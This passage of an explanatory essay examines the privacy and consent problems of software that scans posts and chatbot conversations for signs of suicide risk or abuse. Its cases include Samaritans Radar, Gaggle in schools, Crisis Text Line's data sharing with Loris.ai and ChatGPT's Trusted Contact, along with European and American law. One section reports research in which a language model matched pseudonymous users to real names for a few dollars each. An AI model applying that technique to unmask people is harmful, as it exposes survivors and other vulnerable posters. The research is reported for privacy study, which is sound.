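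The regulator also criticised the charity's preparation. Radar had been in development for a year, but most of the people who tested it had some connection with the project, and many wanted it to succeed. The charity had not carried out a full privacy impact assessment, apparently because it believed, as its website had told users, that "all the data is public, so user privacy is not an issue". The regulator disagreed, saying that an organisation that collects public information must still treat it fairly and consider whether the people concerned would expect it to be used that way. If the organisation is in doubt and cannot ask permission, the regulator said, it should not collect the information.

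### Who a public post is written for

Anyone could open a tweet from an unlocked account, but few people did. Bernal, who taught information law at the University of East Anglia, cited an analysis from the end of 2013 in which 60% of active Twitter accounts had fewer than 100 followers and 97% had fewer than 1,000. Posters could also narrow or widen a tweet's audience. A reply that began with another user's name appeared only in the feeds of people who followed both accounts, while a hashtag brought a tweet to strangers. Someone who replied to a friend late at night could reasonably expect few readers.

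Bernal compared such exchanges to a quiet conversation in a pub, and Pelican Crossing's *Private fears in public places* (2014) developed the comparison. Suppose you tell a friend in a busy pub that you are in despair, and a stranger walks over and asks your friend whether you might be suicidal. You would probably be angry, even though you chose to speak where others could hear and the stranger meant well. Radar also contacted the friend rather than the person in distress. The comparison is weaker in one respect. Unlike talk in a pub, a tweet stays searchable, so people who tweet have less reason to expect that nobody else will notice.

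Some people want as many readers as possible for their posts. A woman who describes an assault under her own name, with a campaign hashtag, is addressing strangers. If she writes the same words under a pseudonym in a survivors' forum, she is probably looking for people who have been through something similar. Software can access both posts equally easily, so a rule based only on access treats them the same. The argument that posts are already public does not apply to school accounts and chatbot conversations, which operators also scan.

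### Contextual integrity

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum offers an explanation for why the two posts differ. In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004), she argued that anyone who gathers information or passes it on should respect the norms of the setting in which people shared it. On this view, privacy does not require secrecy. A patient who tells a doctor about an illness expects the doctor to tell a specialist, but not the patient's employer.

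Nissenbaum's *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (2019) describes any flow of information by five parameters: the person it is about, the sender, the recipient, the type of information, and the transmission principle, which is the condition under which it passes, such as "in confidence" or "with consent". A change to any of them that breaks the norms of the setting is a privacy problem, even if the information was already available.

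Suppose a survivor writes under a pseudonym in a support forum, "He kept a key to my flat, so I push a chair against the door every night." The table compares members who read the post with a hypothetical outside operator that scans the forum and sends alerts.

| Parameter | Members read the post | An outside operator scans it |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The survivor and the former partner | The same two people |
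| Sender | The survivor | The operator |
| Recipient | Forum members, many with similar experiences | The operator's staff and whoever gets the alert |
| Type of information | An account in the survivor's own words | "Probable victim of partner violence", with a score |
| Transmission principle | Members read in order to give and receive support | The operator copies and forwards it without asking |

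Four of the five parameters have changed. Nissenbaum treats such a departure from established norms as a reason for suspicion, not proof of wrongdoing, because some new flows are beneficial. The next step is to consider the interests of the people affected, wider ethical and political values, and the purposes of the setting.

On this view, different uses of the forum's public posts raise different privacy concerns. If the forum's own moderators used a classifier to find urgent posts and replied in the thread with a helpline number, the recipients would belong to the forum and the scan would serve the forum's purpose. If the operator alerted the police, a survivor who had not decided whether to report the partner would lose that choice. A company that sold the flags to insurers could not justify the scan as support for members. A charity sending the survivor a private message is the hardest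 case, because some members would welcome it and others might stop posting.

The theory is harder to apply where a setting has no settled norms, as on a new service, or where its members disagree about them. Established norms can also be bad. Nissenbaum expects critics to object that they often favour the powerful. Family violence is an example, since families may expect members to keep it quiet. A defender of the theory has to reject that expectation on ethical grounds at the second step.

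### What classification adds

Samaritans said that subscribers would have seen the tweets anyway, but it had promoted Radar as a way to see tweets they would otherwise have missed. Radar could help only by showing subscribers those missed tweets, so it necessarily gave some tweets a new audience.

A classifier also attaches a label that the poster did not write. This matters most when the label is inferred rather than disclosed. If a model labels the author of a tweet about eating cereal for dinner as probably depressed, it turns small talk into health information. Nissenbaum discusses a similar case in which a shop worked out from purchases that customers were pregnant. Companies tend to assume that if they may hold the purchase records, they may also hold the conclusions drawn from them. Nissenbaum suggests instead that the norms for information about pregnancy should apply to the purchases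 that reveal it.

Loch, Lopes-Rocha and colleagues (2022) argue in *Ethical Implications of the Use of Language Analysis Technologies* that mental illness has a kind of built-in privacy, because a clinician normally needs the person to talk about thoughts and feelings before making a diagnosis. Software that infers an illness from posts does so without that cooperation.

The label adds less to a plain disclosure, because the poster has already stated the sensitive fact, but it can still change how people read the post. The Information Commissioner's Office observed that an email from Samaritans carries a lot of weight, so a tweet sent in one looks different from the same tweet in a feed.

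Radar also stored the Twitter identifiers of subscribers and the people they followed, every tweet it tagged, and a count of the flags against each person. Anyone with access to that database could have ranked people by how often they seemed to be struggling, which an ordinary reader of Twitter could not easily do. Nissenbaum makes the same distinction with a shopping cart. Ten people who each glance into it on different days learn much less than one company that records its contents every time.

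Fourth, automated detection adds a lasting record. People can delete their tweets but not the copies in someone else's database, and those copies can leak. Public schools in Vancouver, Washington, use Gaggle, a program that scans what students write and search for on school devices and accounts, and saves a screenshot of anything that triggers an alert. When reporters from The Associated Press and The Seattle Times requested records to find out what kind of writing the program flagged, the district sent them links to the screenshots without realising that no password protected them.

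Anyone with the links, including the reporters, could open almost 3,500 sensitive documents with the students' names still on them. The Hechinger Report, which published the investigation, describes writing about depression, suicide, addiction and eating disorders, along with poems, college essays and role-play with chatbots. Little of this was meant for the public. Gaggle had gathered some of the students' most private writing in one place by saving what it flagged.

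Gaggle's screenshot links exposed the documents because they opened without a login. The district apologised, and Gaggle now requires a login once 72 hours have passed. Until then the links still open without one so that emergency staff, who often get alerts on their phones late at night, can respond quickly.

### When the flag is correct

The most serious objection to Radar was that it could alert abusers when their victims were in distress, and better accuracy would not have prevented this. If a woman tweeted "I can't do this any more" and Radar correctly flagged it as a sign of distress, a man who used to beat her and still followed her account could have received the alert by subscribing. The petition against Radar warned that it would help stalkers and bullies to strike when their targets were "especially down". Users could block followers they knew to be dangerous, but they could not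 see which of their followers were subscribers.

Nobody documented such a case during Radar's nine days. The regulator said it had received no complaints of damage, but this is weak reassurance because posters could not know who had received alerts about them.

Flags have exposed students in schools. At least six students in the Vancouver documents had written about being gay or transgender, or about distress over their gender, and the flags may have outed them to staff. An LGBTQ+ advocate told the school board in Durham, North Carolina, that one student's unsupportive family learned of the student's sexuality or gender identity because of a Gaggle alert about self-harm. The alert may well have been correct. A Vancouver counsellor estimated that the district contacts parents immediately in about half of cases, which is dangerous if the parent is the problem, as it was for many of the children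 in the Crisis Text Line study.

An accurate label can also do harm through stigma. Loch and colleagues note that people may look down on and avoid someone with a psychiatric diagnosis, and that the person may come to share their opinion. An employer who bought or came across a correct flag for suicidal thoughts could pass over an applicant, who would never learn the reason and so could not contest it.

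### Writing less

People may stop writing things if they know that software will read them. Samaritans now lists self-censorship among the concerns that led it to suspend Radar. A student in Oklahoma told the reporters that she stopped searching for anything personal on her school laptop, even questions about her period, after she found out about Gaggle. The Vancouver counsellor said that students find a workaround once they know the software is flagging them. *As surveillance grows, student privacy protections lag* (Hurkadli and Stewart, 2026) also points to research suggesting that students may express themselves less fully when they know that someone is monitoring them.

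This evidence is mostly individual accounts and doesn't show how many disclosures go unwritten. The effect matters to operators as well as posters, because sensitivity is measured only on the disclosures that people write. A system could score 95% while driving the most frightened people away. Nissenbaum similarly argues that patients who fear their information will spread may lie to doctors or avoid them, which puts their own health and other people's at risk.

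Monitoring can also encourage students to disclose. A former superintendent near Seattle described a middle school student, possibly a victim of trafficking, who asked for help by writing on an account monitored by software, knowing that staff would read it.

Secret scanning avoids self-censorship only until someone finds out about it. In Durham, a teacher promised a student that an assignment about mental health would be confidential, and the scanning software Gaggle then alerted school officials to something private the student had disclosed. A classmate said that nobody in the room, including the teacher, had known the district was trying out the software. The school board voted to stop using Gaggle in 2023.

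### From a pseudonym to a name

Many survivors post under a pseudonym, which protects them only as long as identifying them takes more effort than anyone is willing to make. Language models have reduced that effort. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested a language model with web access on 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles. The researchers removed the links and other direct identifiers, then asked the model to identify each person. It correctly identified 67% of them, and 90% of the names it gave were right, at a cost of $1 to $4 per person.

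The researchers warn that these people were easier to find than most, because someone who links to a LinkedIn profile is not trying to hide. In two smaller tests on Reddit users, the model identified between 25% and 52% of them. The researchers also tested it on partly redacted interviews with scientists that Anthropic had published. It appeared to identify 9 of the 33 scientists, though the team had to judge the matches by hand and could not be certain of them.

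None of these tests used disclosures of abuse or mental illness. A survivor might write less than a programmer about employers and projects, but more about children's ages, a town or the date of a court hearing, so the success rate for disclosures could be higher or lower. Either way, an operator can't make a collection of disclosures anonymous just by deleting the usernames. If a researcher quotes a post word for word, a search engine may be enough to find its author.

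Stored flags also become more dangerous as re-identification tools improve. A list of pseudonyms marked "probable victim of partner violence" may reveal little when an operator compiles it, but someone who obtains it years later may be able to match the pseudonyms to names.

### Other people in a disclosure

Anyone who identifies the poster of "My uncle abused me when I was nine" has probably identified the uncle too, so the poster's pseudonym protected them both. Other disclosures involve people who have done nothing wrong, such as a friend who described an assault in confidence and does not know that the poster has repeated it online. An opt-out like Radar's does not protect the people mentioned in posts, because it applies only to the accounts that post.

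The uncle's interest in privacy does not justify stopping the survivor from speaking. In Nissenbaum's terms, telling other survivors what he did can be an appropriate flow of information. A database that lists him as a perpetrator creates a different flow, because it turns one person's account into an entry that strangers may treat as established fact, and he has no chance to answer it.

How much identifying detail an operator needs depends on its purpose. A researcher who studies how survivors describe abuse can usually discard names, places and family relationships before storing the text. A child-protection service needs those details to find out whether the alleged abuser still lives with a child.

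## Consent to being scanned

Operators could avoid many of these privacy problems by asking posters first, but a recorded "yes" is not always valid consent. Research ethics and data protection law broadly share four conditions for validity. If a chatbot company asks a user to accept software that looks for signs of suicidal thoughts, the user needs to know what the software reads, what it looks for and who may hear about a flag. They must be able to refuse without losing something they need. Their agreement must cover a specific purpose, so the company can't later use the flags to choose advertisements. They must also be able to withdraw without much trouble.

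A user who consents to scanning agrees to several things at once. Software scans the conversation, an employee may read it if the software flags it, and the company may send an alert, keep a record or reuse the text. Someone might accept a scan that brings up a helpline number but refuse one that emails their mother.

### Who says yes

Consent to being scanned can come from four different people or bodies. The examples in the table are Samaritans Radar, the Gaggle school software, OpenAI's parental alerts and OpenAI's Trusted Contact.

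| Who agrees | Does the poster know? | Can the poster refuse? | Is the purpose specific? | Can the poster withdraw? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The watcher (Radar) | Only by chance | Not beforehand | Partly: signs of distress, but any follower could subscribe | By writing to the charity |
| The institution (Gaggle) | Sometimes | Only by avoiding school accounts | No, it covers many kinds of risk | Only by avoiding school accounts |
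| A parent (parental alerts) | Depends partly on the parent | Hard if the parent insists | Yes, signs of acute distress | Hard if the parent insists |
| The poster (Trusted Contact) | Yes | Yes, for alerts | Yes, serious concern about suicide | Yes, in the settings |

Only Radar's subscribers agreed to its scanning. A school district that buys monitoring software at least has some responsibility for the pupils it monitors, and it makes many other decisions for them without asking. It could argue that its duty to keep pupils safe justifies monitoring them without consent, but it should make that argument openly rather than treat its own contract as the pupils' agreement. A pupil who needs a monitored account for homework has no real way to refuse.

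A parent's agreement carries more weight, because parents routinely consent to medical treatment for young children. On ChatGPT, parents and guardians can receive an alert when a linked teenager's account shows signs of acute distress. But the person who agrees to the alerts also receives them, so an abusive parent could agree to a system that warns them when the child starts to talk about the abuse.

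Parents also need reliable information about the product. *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that the group, Common Sense Media, found failures in five key areas.

### Agreeing in advance

Under advance consent, a person agrees while well to a step that someone else may take later, in a crisis. This lets people decide calmly who should know. OpenAI's Trusted Contact, launched for ChatGPT in May 2026, applies the idea on a large scale.

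A ChatGPT user can name a friend or relative, who has a week to accept, and ChatGPT may alert that person after an automated flag and a human review. According to OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, each user can name only one contact, who must be an adult, and the feature doesn't cover workplace or university accounts. The invitation explains the role. If the person declines or doesn't reply, the user is notified and can choose someone else.

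After a conversation is flagged, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact. OpenAI promises that unless the user gets this notice, no reviewer will see the conversation and the contact will not be notified.

OpenAI's published sample of the alert contains no transcript. It names the user, gives the reason for the alert in one sentence and asks the contact to get in touch. It also says that the system may have misread the conversation and that the contact is not responsible for keeping the user safe.

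The trusted contact also has to consent, which is unusual, since people often name a relative as an emergency contact without asking. OpenAI's *Being someone's trusted contact* explains that the contact, whose role is to check in and listen, needs no ChatGPT account and can decline or leave.

This comes closer to valid consent than the other three arrangements, but the user agrees only to the alert and not to the scan. ChatGPT looks for signs of distress whether or not anyone has named a contact. Users are also notified before human review but not asked for permission. They can remove their contact at any time, but OpenAI does not explain whether this would stop an alert that reviewers are already considering. One reason not to offer a veto at that point is that people who, when well, want to be stopped may refuse help during a crisis. Without a veto, though, users need to understand when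 they sign up that they may not be able to stop an alert.

The news can also reach people the user did not agree to tell. OpenAI advises contacts who can't reach the user to consider asking another trusted person to check on the user, and to call the emergency services if they fear immediate danger. If a woman chose her sister as her contact because she did not want her husband to know, her sister might still call him.

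Trusted Contact covers talk of suicide, so an account of abuse alone would not trigger it. A version for abuse would let survivors choose someone other than the abuser, unlike default alerts to parents or partners. But a controlling partner might insist on being the contact, or find the invitation on a shared device.

### The people who never opt in

Users can hardly consent to a feature they have never heard of. For NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026), a reporter checked how users learn about ChatGPT's Trusted Contact feature. The reporter, the reporter's editor and several other users they asked had never received a prompt about it. A colleague who had never used ChatGPT then set up an account on her phone and saw no mention of the feature during setup.

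When the reporter asked the chatbot about the feature by voice, it suggested that she might be thinking of another app. She had to insist before it confirmed that the feature existed. It added that it could not notify anyone if a user had not set up a contact. OpenAI told NPR that the feature was not yet available in voice conversations, which may explain part of the confusion. OpenAI also said that ChatGPT "may" suggest the feature to someone who is typing and appears to have suicidal thoughts and significant distress.

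The suicide-prevention experts NPR interviewed saw some value in the feature. Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who runs a non-profit in the field, had held focus groups with people who live with suicidal thoughts or have survived an attempt. Participants wanted to choose someone in advance, while they were thinking clearly. Whiteside tried the set-up and found it simple, but thought it might be harder for someone who was very upset. Holly Wilcox of Johns Hopkins University said that ideally OpenAI would offer the feature to every user before an emergency.

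Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic at the University of Alabama, was more doubtful. People seriously considering suicide often believe they are a burden on others, so they may not want to name anyone. A trained clinician can work through that belief with a patient and help them decide whom to contact, but Lockman did not think a chatbot could do the same. She still saw the feature as another chance for people to get human support.

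An operator that waits for consent therefore covers fewer people. NPR estimates from OpenAI's data that more than a million people a week discuss suicide or self-harm with ChatGPT. OpenAI described adoption of Trusted Contact as good but gave no figures. If 2% of a million such users had named a contact, there would be nobody to alert for the other 980,000. Radar had wide coverage because the charity monitored people without asking for their consent.

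The people who don't opt in are also likely to include many who most need help. Some are ashamed, some have never told anyone, and some have nobody to name as a contact. An operator can ask everyone to choose at sign-up, with an easy way to decline, which would raise coverage without weakening consent. Switching the feature on for everyone wouldn't work, because the operator would not know whom to alert. Asking when someone is in distress reaches people who missed the first question, but they are less able to think it through at that point.

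Scanning without consent also misses people, because some stop writing when they learn about it. Nobody has published figures that would let an operator compare this loss with the number of people missed when consent is required.

### Research without asking

Researchers who study public posts rarely ask the posters for consent. University ethics boards, which review research on people before it starts, often exempt studies of public posts or waive consent. For *Detecting Narcissistic Personality Disorder Traits on Forums* (2026), Aladağ, Özgür and colleagues collected 75,985 posts from four Reddit communities and trained models to find signs of narcissistic personality disorder. Two psychiatrists labelled 966 posts, partly according to whether the poster showed such signs. The ethics board exempted the study and waived consent because the posts were public.

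Aladağ and colleagues kept no usernames and paraphrased their examples so that nobody could search for the originals. They acknowledge that the posters never explicitly agreed and may not expect their words to inform mental health algorithms. The study went beyond what posters had disclosed, since psychiatrists who had never met them judged whether they showed traits of a stigmatised disorder. The posters had no chance to object.

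Ethics boards commonly rule that studies of social media posts are not research on human subjects. A board at Michigan State University ruled this way on *Identifying and Understanding Communities Using Twitter to Connect About Depression* (2018), which analysed tweets in which people described their own depression. The review *Machine Learning for Multimodal Mental Health Detection* (2024) found that studies using social media seldom mention consent.

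Eysenbach (2025), in *Crisis Text Line and Loris.ai Controversy Highlights the Complexity of Informed Consent*, explains that review boards routinely waive consent when researchers have removed identifying details. The rationale is that people who can't be identified face little risk. That is less convincing now that language models can match pseudonymous accounts to names for a few dollars each.

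Researchers have involved posters without contacting each one. Before analysing tweets from the support community #bipolarclub, a researcher on *Understanding How Discourse Themes in an Online Mental Health Community on Twitter/X* (2025) explained the project to the community's organisers in private messages, and they supported it. Organisers can't consent for every member, but they can warn a researcher that members would object. For *#WhyWeTweetMH* (2017), researchers asked people on Twitter why they discussed mental health there, and put a research notice in the tweets that spread the hashtag, so people who replied had a chance to know what their answers were for.

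In data donation, participants hand over their own posts or messages. *Toward Trauma-Informed Research Practices with Youth in HCI* (Razi, Seberger and colleagues, 2024) describes a study in which people aged 13 to 21 shared their private Instagram messages and marked the ones that had made them feel unsafe. The researchers then interviewed 30 of them. Participants said that looking back over the messages had been uncomfortable, but that they were glad to have taken part and had learned more about online risks. They expected the researchers to guard the data carefully, and the hope of making the internet safer for others eased their worries.

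All 30 interviewees had already agreed to share their messages, so the interviews don't cover people who refused. Private conversations also have at least two authors, and a donor can't consent for the others. Owen, Lynham and colleagues (2024) suggest in *AI for Analyzing Mental Health Disorders Among Social Media Users* that platforms could invite people to donate each post to research as they publish it. Someone could then share a post about insomnia and keep back one about a violent partner. Researchers would have to account for differences between the posts people donate and those they keep.

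### What posters say when asked

For *Ethical issues in using Twitter for population-level depression monitoring*, Mikal, Hurst and Conway (2016) held five focus groups in the western United States with 26 Twitter users, 16 of whom reported a diagnosis of depression. The researchers asked mainly about analysing public tweets to estimate how common depression is. Most participants accepted this if the results were anonymous and covered large groups. One compared it to fluoride in drinking water, which people can't really refuse but which does more good than harm.

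Many participants thought that posting in public amounted to consent. But some also believed that deleting old tweets would remove them, or that nobody could scroll back far enough to find them, so their consent was based partly on a misunderstanding of what they were consenting to. Participants found standard terms and conditions unclear about data use, and one called them "a wall of text that no one ever reads". They wanted services to explain plainly how they use data when people open an account.

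They were more divided about software that singles out individuals. Some feared stigma, and a woman with a history of depression said that being told by an algorithm that she seemed low might make her feel worse. Others thought the software might detect depression in people whose friends had stopped paying attention, and liked the idea of a psychiatrist using it to follow a patient's mood between appointments, if the patient agreed. People who support counting how many people are depressed may therefore not support alerts about individuals.

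More recent studies of young people had similar findings. In a 2025 web survey, *Exploring the Views of Young People*, respondents were less willing to share social media data than health data for mental health research, because they considered social media data more personal. Those with a history of self-harm did not differ significantly from the others. Young patients interviewed for *Factors that affect clinical youth engagement in digital mental health research* (2025) worried more about sharing social media than questionnaire answers, and one described social media as an escape from the stress of life. In the UK study *#BeSeen* (2024), most young participants were positive about sharing their posts, but most also stressed the need for consent. "They need to ask first," said one. "If they ask, I wouldn't mind."

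Some people want researchers to ask before using their posts, for reasons other than anonymity. Reynolds (2020), in *Psychologists are mining social media posts for mental health research*, interviewed a man who had written on Twitter about things he was telling nobody else while he feared losing his job. He willingly answers surveys on mental health but objects to researchers collecting his old posts. Full consent matters more to him because mental health staff had dismissed his experiences before. A woman who had blogged about depression and trauma asked what she and her community would gain from such research, since she had to pay for her own therapy.

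Most of these studies reached people willing to talk to researchers about research, who are probably more comfortable with it than others. Mikal and colleagues' participants included 17 men and had an average age of 27, and the best source of recruits was a city's page on Reddit. In a pilot, the team had tried anonymous mental health forums, where many researchers collect disclosures, but very few people responded. The studies also asked mainly about depression and self-harm, so they are weak evidence of what survivors of abuse would accept.

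### Crisis Text Line and Loris.ai

Consent to one use does not automatically cover another, a problem Crisis Text Line faced when it shared its conversations with a company. Reierson (2024), a former volunteer whose own messages are in the data, traces the history in *Commentary on "Protecting User Privacy and Rights in Academic Data-Sharing Partnerships"*. In 2016 the service's website promised researchers that it would never share data for commercial use: "Never ever ever." By the end of July 2017 the promise was gone.

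That November, Crisis Text Line's chief executive set up Loris.ai, a for-profit company, and ran both organisations. In January 2018 Loris received a licence to use the conversations, with identifying details removed, and later built software for customer service staff. Crisis Text Line kept a significant share in the company.

Politico reported Crisis Text Line's data-sharing arrangement with Loris on 28 January 2022. Three days later, Crisis Text Line announced in *An Update on Data Privacy, Our Community and Our Service* that it had stopped sharing data and had asked Loris to delete the data it held. It added that Loris had not accessed any data since the beginning of 2020.

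Texters had formally agreed to the terms, which were linked in an automatic reply to their first message. Jennifer King, a privacy researcher at Stanford, distinguished this legal consent from meaningful consent in remarks quoted by the BBC's *Mental health helpline ends data-sharing relationship*. The technology researcher danah boyd, a founding member of the service's board, agreed, writing in *Crisis Text Line, from my perspective* (2022) that nobody in crisis reads legal language and that terms of service are not consent.

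WIRED's *The Real Harm of Crisis Text Line's Data Sharing* presents readers with a hypothetical message saying plainly that their conversation would help a for-profit company build customer service tools. Some people would keep texting because they needed help that night, but that would hardly be a free choice.

Children used the service too, and Reierson notes that research on children normally faces stricter rules. Texters could have their data deleted by sending a code word, but boyd explains that counsellors told them about it only if they asked.

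The service's defenders stress that it removed identifying details. Trujillo (2025), the charity's chief executive, writes in *Response From Crisis Text Line* that it never made money from identifiable information and gained nothing financially from Loris. She says it hoped its methods for calming people could reduce stress elsewhere and help pay for the service. boyd voted for the arrangement because teaching more people these skills might reduce the need for a crisis line, but would not do so again.

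EPIC (2022), an American privacy organisation, had earlier praised how the service shared data with academics, but it objected to the commercial use. It argued that the arrangement took commercial value from people's most vulnerable moments, however well the service anonymised the data or worded its terms. Silicon Republic raised a more practical doubt, that people can sometimes be traced from anonymised records. The disagreement is about whether people have a say in how others use their words, or only in whether those words can be traced to them.

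boyd's account of the charity's other uses of the data shows that reuse is a matter of degree. The service learned from past conversations how to train counsellors. When too few counsellors were available, it also analysed incoming messages before anyone had replied, so that those in most physical danger would be answered first. Texters had not explicitly agreed to either, but both uses help people who text a crisis line, which is close to what the texters came for. boyd argues that it would have been unethical not to use the data for training. A customer service tool is much harder to defend in this way.

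Eysenbach recommends that organisations set up independent ethics boards, but a board can protect people only from plans it knows about. Crisis Text Line had a data ethics committee, and according to Reierson, one of its members said the organisation had not told them about Loris.

### When a life is at risk

boyd also defends acting against a person's wishes in some cases. When a texter poses an imminent life-or-death risk to themselves or someone else, Crisis Text Line alerts the emergency services even if the texter has not agreed. People are usually the best judges of their own interests, but a severe crisis can distort their judgement for a while. Death also rules out every later choice, while an unwanted visit from an ambulance crew does not. Emergency medicine works on a similar principle, and doctors treat an unconscious patient without waiting for a signature.

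This argument applies when someone already believes a person is in danger. It does not so easily justify scanning millions of people to find out who is. A supporter of scanning can reply that software does a poster very little harm if it reads a message and finds nothing. That is plausible if the operator keeps no record and few flags are wrong, but much less so if the software saves what it flags, as Gaggle does, or if about half of its flags are mistaken, as in the audit of the Ash chatbot.

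An emergency also justifies only steps that are likely to help. Reynolds quotes Anna Kolliakou, who led research linking tweets to demand for mental health services, as arguing that nobody should contact users uninvited until there is firm evidence that such systems work. Sarah Knowles, a health researcher, told Reynolds that she had never seen a convincing example of someone being helped by being singled out on social media, and that it might make them feel attacked. According to boyd, even Crisis Text Line doesn't always learn from emergency responders whether a texter survived the night.

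People who know that a service might call the authorities may withhold their name or address, as some children who texted Crisis Text Line did. boyd supports the service's efforts to rely less on emergency call centres while keeping them as an option.

The case for overriding consent is stronger on a crisis line than on a social network, because someone who texts a crisis line has asked for help, while someone who posts in a forum may only want to be heard. The case is weak for most disclosures of past abuse. An adult who writes about an assault ten years ago is usually in no immediate danger, and an operator that reported it to the police would take that decision away from the survivor. But a child who is being abused now may be unable to get help unless an adult steps in.

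## Laws that restrict detection and laws that require it

Whether an operator may legally scan posts without consent depends largely on where the poster is. European law bans processing health information unless an exception applies. Several American states now require companies that offer companion chatbots, which are built to act as friends or confidants, to check whether users express suicidal thoughts.

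### Health data in Europe

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since May 2018 to nearly every organisation that handles information about identifiable people in the EU. Article 9 bans processing certain kinds of information, including data about a person's health, sex life or sexual orientation, with ten exceptions. Health includes mental health, so "I've been thinking about dying since Sunday" is health data once software links it to an account.

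Article 9 of the GDPR does not list abuse as a special category of data. An account of a beating becomes health data if it mentions injuries or panic attacks, and an account of sexual abuse arguably concerns the victim's sex life. But "He keeps my bank card and checks the mileage on the car" may fall outside Article 9, which leaves some disclosures of abuse with less protection than a remark about feeling depressed. Article 10 also protects the alleged abuser by restricting the processing of data about criminal offences. The UK, which kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, applies that restriction to allegations too.

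An operator can rely on explicit consent, which takes more than a line in the terms of service. Without it, the operator might turn to the exception for "vital interests", which applies only when the person is physically or legally incapable of consenting, as an unconscious patient is. Someone typing a message can usually consent. Samaritans invoked a similar exception for Radar under the UK's 1998 law. Information Rights and Wrongs replied that scanning could hardly be necessary to protect lives when it produced so many false positives and the charity had no control over what subscribers did next.

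Governments can also create exceptions for reasons of substantial public interest. Under the UK's safeguarding exception, an organisation may process health data to protect a child or an adult at risk, even without consent if asking for it would defeat the purpose. A charity looking for children in danger has a better case under this exception than Radar had.

### Posts the poster has "manifestly made public"

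Another exception covers information that a person has "manifestly made public". In a comment on the Information Rights and Wrongs post, one reader argued that a tweet plainly qualifies. The blog's author replied that Radar also handled its own assessment that the person who tweeted might need help, which that person had not published.

The Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, has since read the exception narrowly in *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023). It held that people do not make information public merely by visiting a website. What they type into a site or share through its buttons counts as public only if they have explicitly chosen, through settings they understood, to show it to an unlimited number of people. A post in a closed survivors' group fails that test. A public post might pass, unless the poster misunderstood who could see it, as some of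 Mikal and colleagues' participants did.

Disclosing one fact publicly does not allow companies to process other data on the same subject, either. The Austrian privacy campaigner Max Schrems had mentioned being gay at a public panel discussion. In 2024 the court held that this did not entitle Facebook to process other data about his sexual orientation, collected elsewhere, to personalise advertising. By the same reasoning, a woman's tweet that she has bipolar disorder would not entitle a company to analyse the rest of her writing for signs of mania.

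### Sensitive facts that software works out

Three rulings deal with information that is sensitive only because of what someone can deduce from it. The first, in 2022, concerned a Lithuanian anti-corruption law that required officials' declarations of interests, including their partners' names, to be published online. A partner's name can reveal sexual orientation, so the court treated publishing it as processing sensitive data.

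In the *Meta* case the court added that the ban applies whether or not the revealed information is correct, and whether or not the company was trying to obtain it. In the *Lindenapotheke* case (2024), it held that orders for pharmacy-only medicines on Amazon are health data about the customer, even though the customer might be buying for somebody else, because a probable link between the medicine and the customer is enough.

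An operator therefore gains little by arguing that a score is only a guess. The label "probably depressed" is very likely health data about the poster, even if it is a false positive. This reading is hard to limit, because almost any text supports some inference about its author. None of the three rulings settles whether software that scans a million messages and keeps a record of fifty has processed health data about fifty people or a million.

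Anyone who processes health data on a large scale must also assess the risks beforehand, a step the Information Commissioner criticised Samaritans for neglecting.

### Emotion recognition and plain text

The EU's AI Act of 2024 bans AI that infers people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban doesn't cover a school that scans essays for despair, because the Act defines emotion recognition as inference from biometric data, meaning measurements of the body or of behaviour, such as a face, a voice or a way of walking. Under the European Commission's guidelines of February 2025, the ban covers software that infers a mood from the rhythm of someone's typing, but not from the words they wrote.

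So the AI Act's ban does not stop schools from running a text classifier, and the GDPR remains the main obstacle. New York's law on AI companions, reproduced in Public.law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1700*, defines emotion recognition more broadly, to include the analysis of text. But the law uses the term only to describe which chatbots it covers, and does not ban such analysis.

### Gaps in American privacy law

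The United States has no general counterpart to Article 9. Its best-known health-privacy law, HIPAA, binds health insurers, most doctors and hospitals, and the companies that handle data for them. It protects a sentence about suicidal thoughts in a psychiatrist's notes, but not the same sentence on Reddit, in an ordinary ChatGPT conversation or on most crisis lines. A separate education law covers school records.

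The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, covers part of the gap. In 2023 it brought a case against BetterHelp, which sells online counselling. The company's sign-up questionnaire asked about depression and suicidal thoughts, among other things, and the company promised to keep users' information private. According to the FTC, BetterHelp then passed email addresses, IP addresses and questionnaire information to Facebook, Snapchat, Pinterest and the advertising firm Criteo. BetterHelp paid $7.8 million and accepted a ban on sharing health data for advertising, without admitting wrongdoing.

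The FTC treated even an email address as sensitive, since its presence on BetterHelp's list indicated that the owner was seeking therapy. The European court reasoned similarly about medicine orders. But the FTC's case rested heavily on BetterHelp's broken promises, and a company that openly announced its scanning would be harder to pursue. The FTC also has little authority over charities, so it could act more easily against Loris.ai than against Crisis Text Line.

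Washington State's My Health My Data Act, which has applied to most companies since March 2024, protects information that identifies a person's past, present or future mental or physical health. This expressly includes conclusions that algorithms or machine learning draw from non-health information. Inferring a fact counts as collecting it, so a company needs consent unless the inference is necessary for something the person asked for. Individuals can sue.

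The Act therefore covers a mood score computed from someone's private messages, but not information that people have knowingly made public. It also permits companies to process health data to detect illegal activity. This helps an operator looking for child abuse more than one looking for suicidal thoughts, since suicide is not a crime. Government agencies and contractors acting for them are exempt, so the Act does not protect the students in Vancouver, Washington, from Gaggle.

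Few states have gone as far as Washington. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, rejected a health-data privacy bill in December 2025 but signed bills on AI and social media, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hochul Signs a Wave of Tech Legislation in NY* (2025).

### Chatbots that must look for suicidal talk

Since 5 November 2025, New York has prohibited anyone from providing an AI companion unless it makes reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts or self-harm and refers the user to a crisis service (New York State Senate, *Prohibitions and requirements*, 2025). California followed in January 2026, and both states passed a second law in the autumn of 2026.

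| Law | In force | Chatbots covered | What the operator must detect | Who is told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York, first law | November 2025 | Those that remember users, ask unprompted questions about emotions and discuss personal matters | Suicidal thoughts and self-harm | The user |
| California, SB 243 | January 2026 | Those able to meet social needs and sustain a relationship | Suicidal thoughts and self-harm | The user |
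| California, Adam's Law | Main duties from July 2027 | The same, if they admit children | Also a credible, imminent threat by a child | The child, and in some cases a parent |
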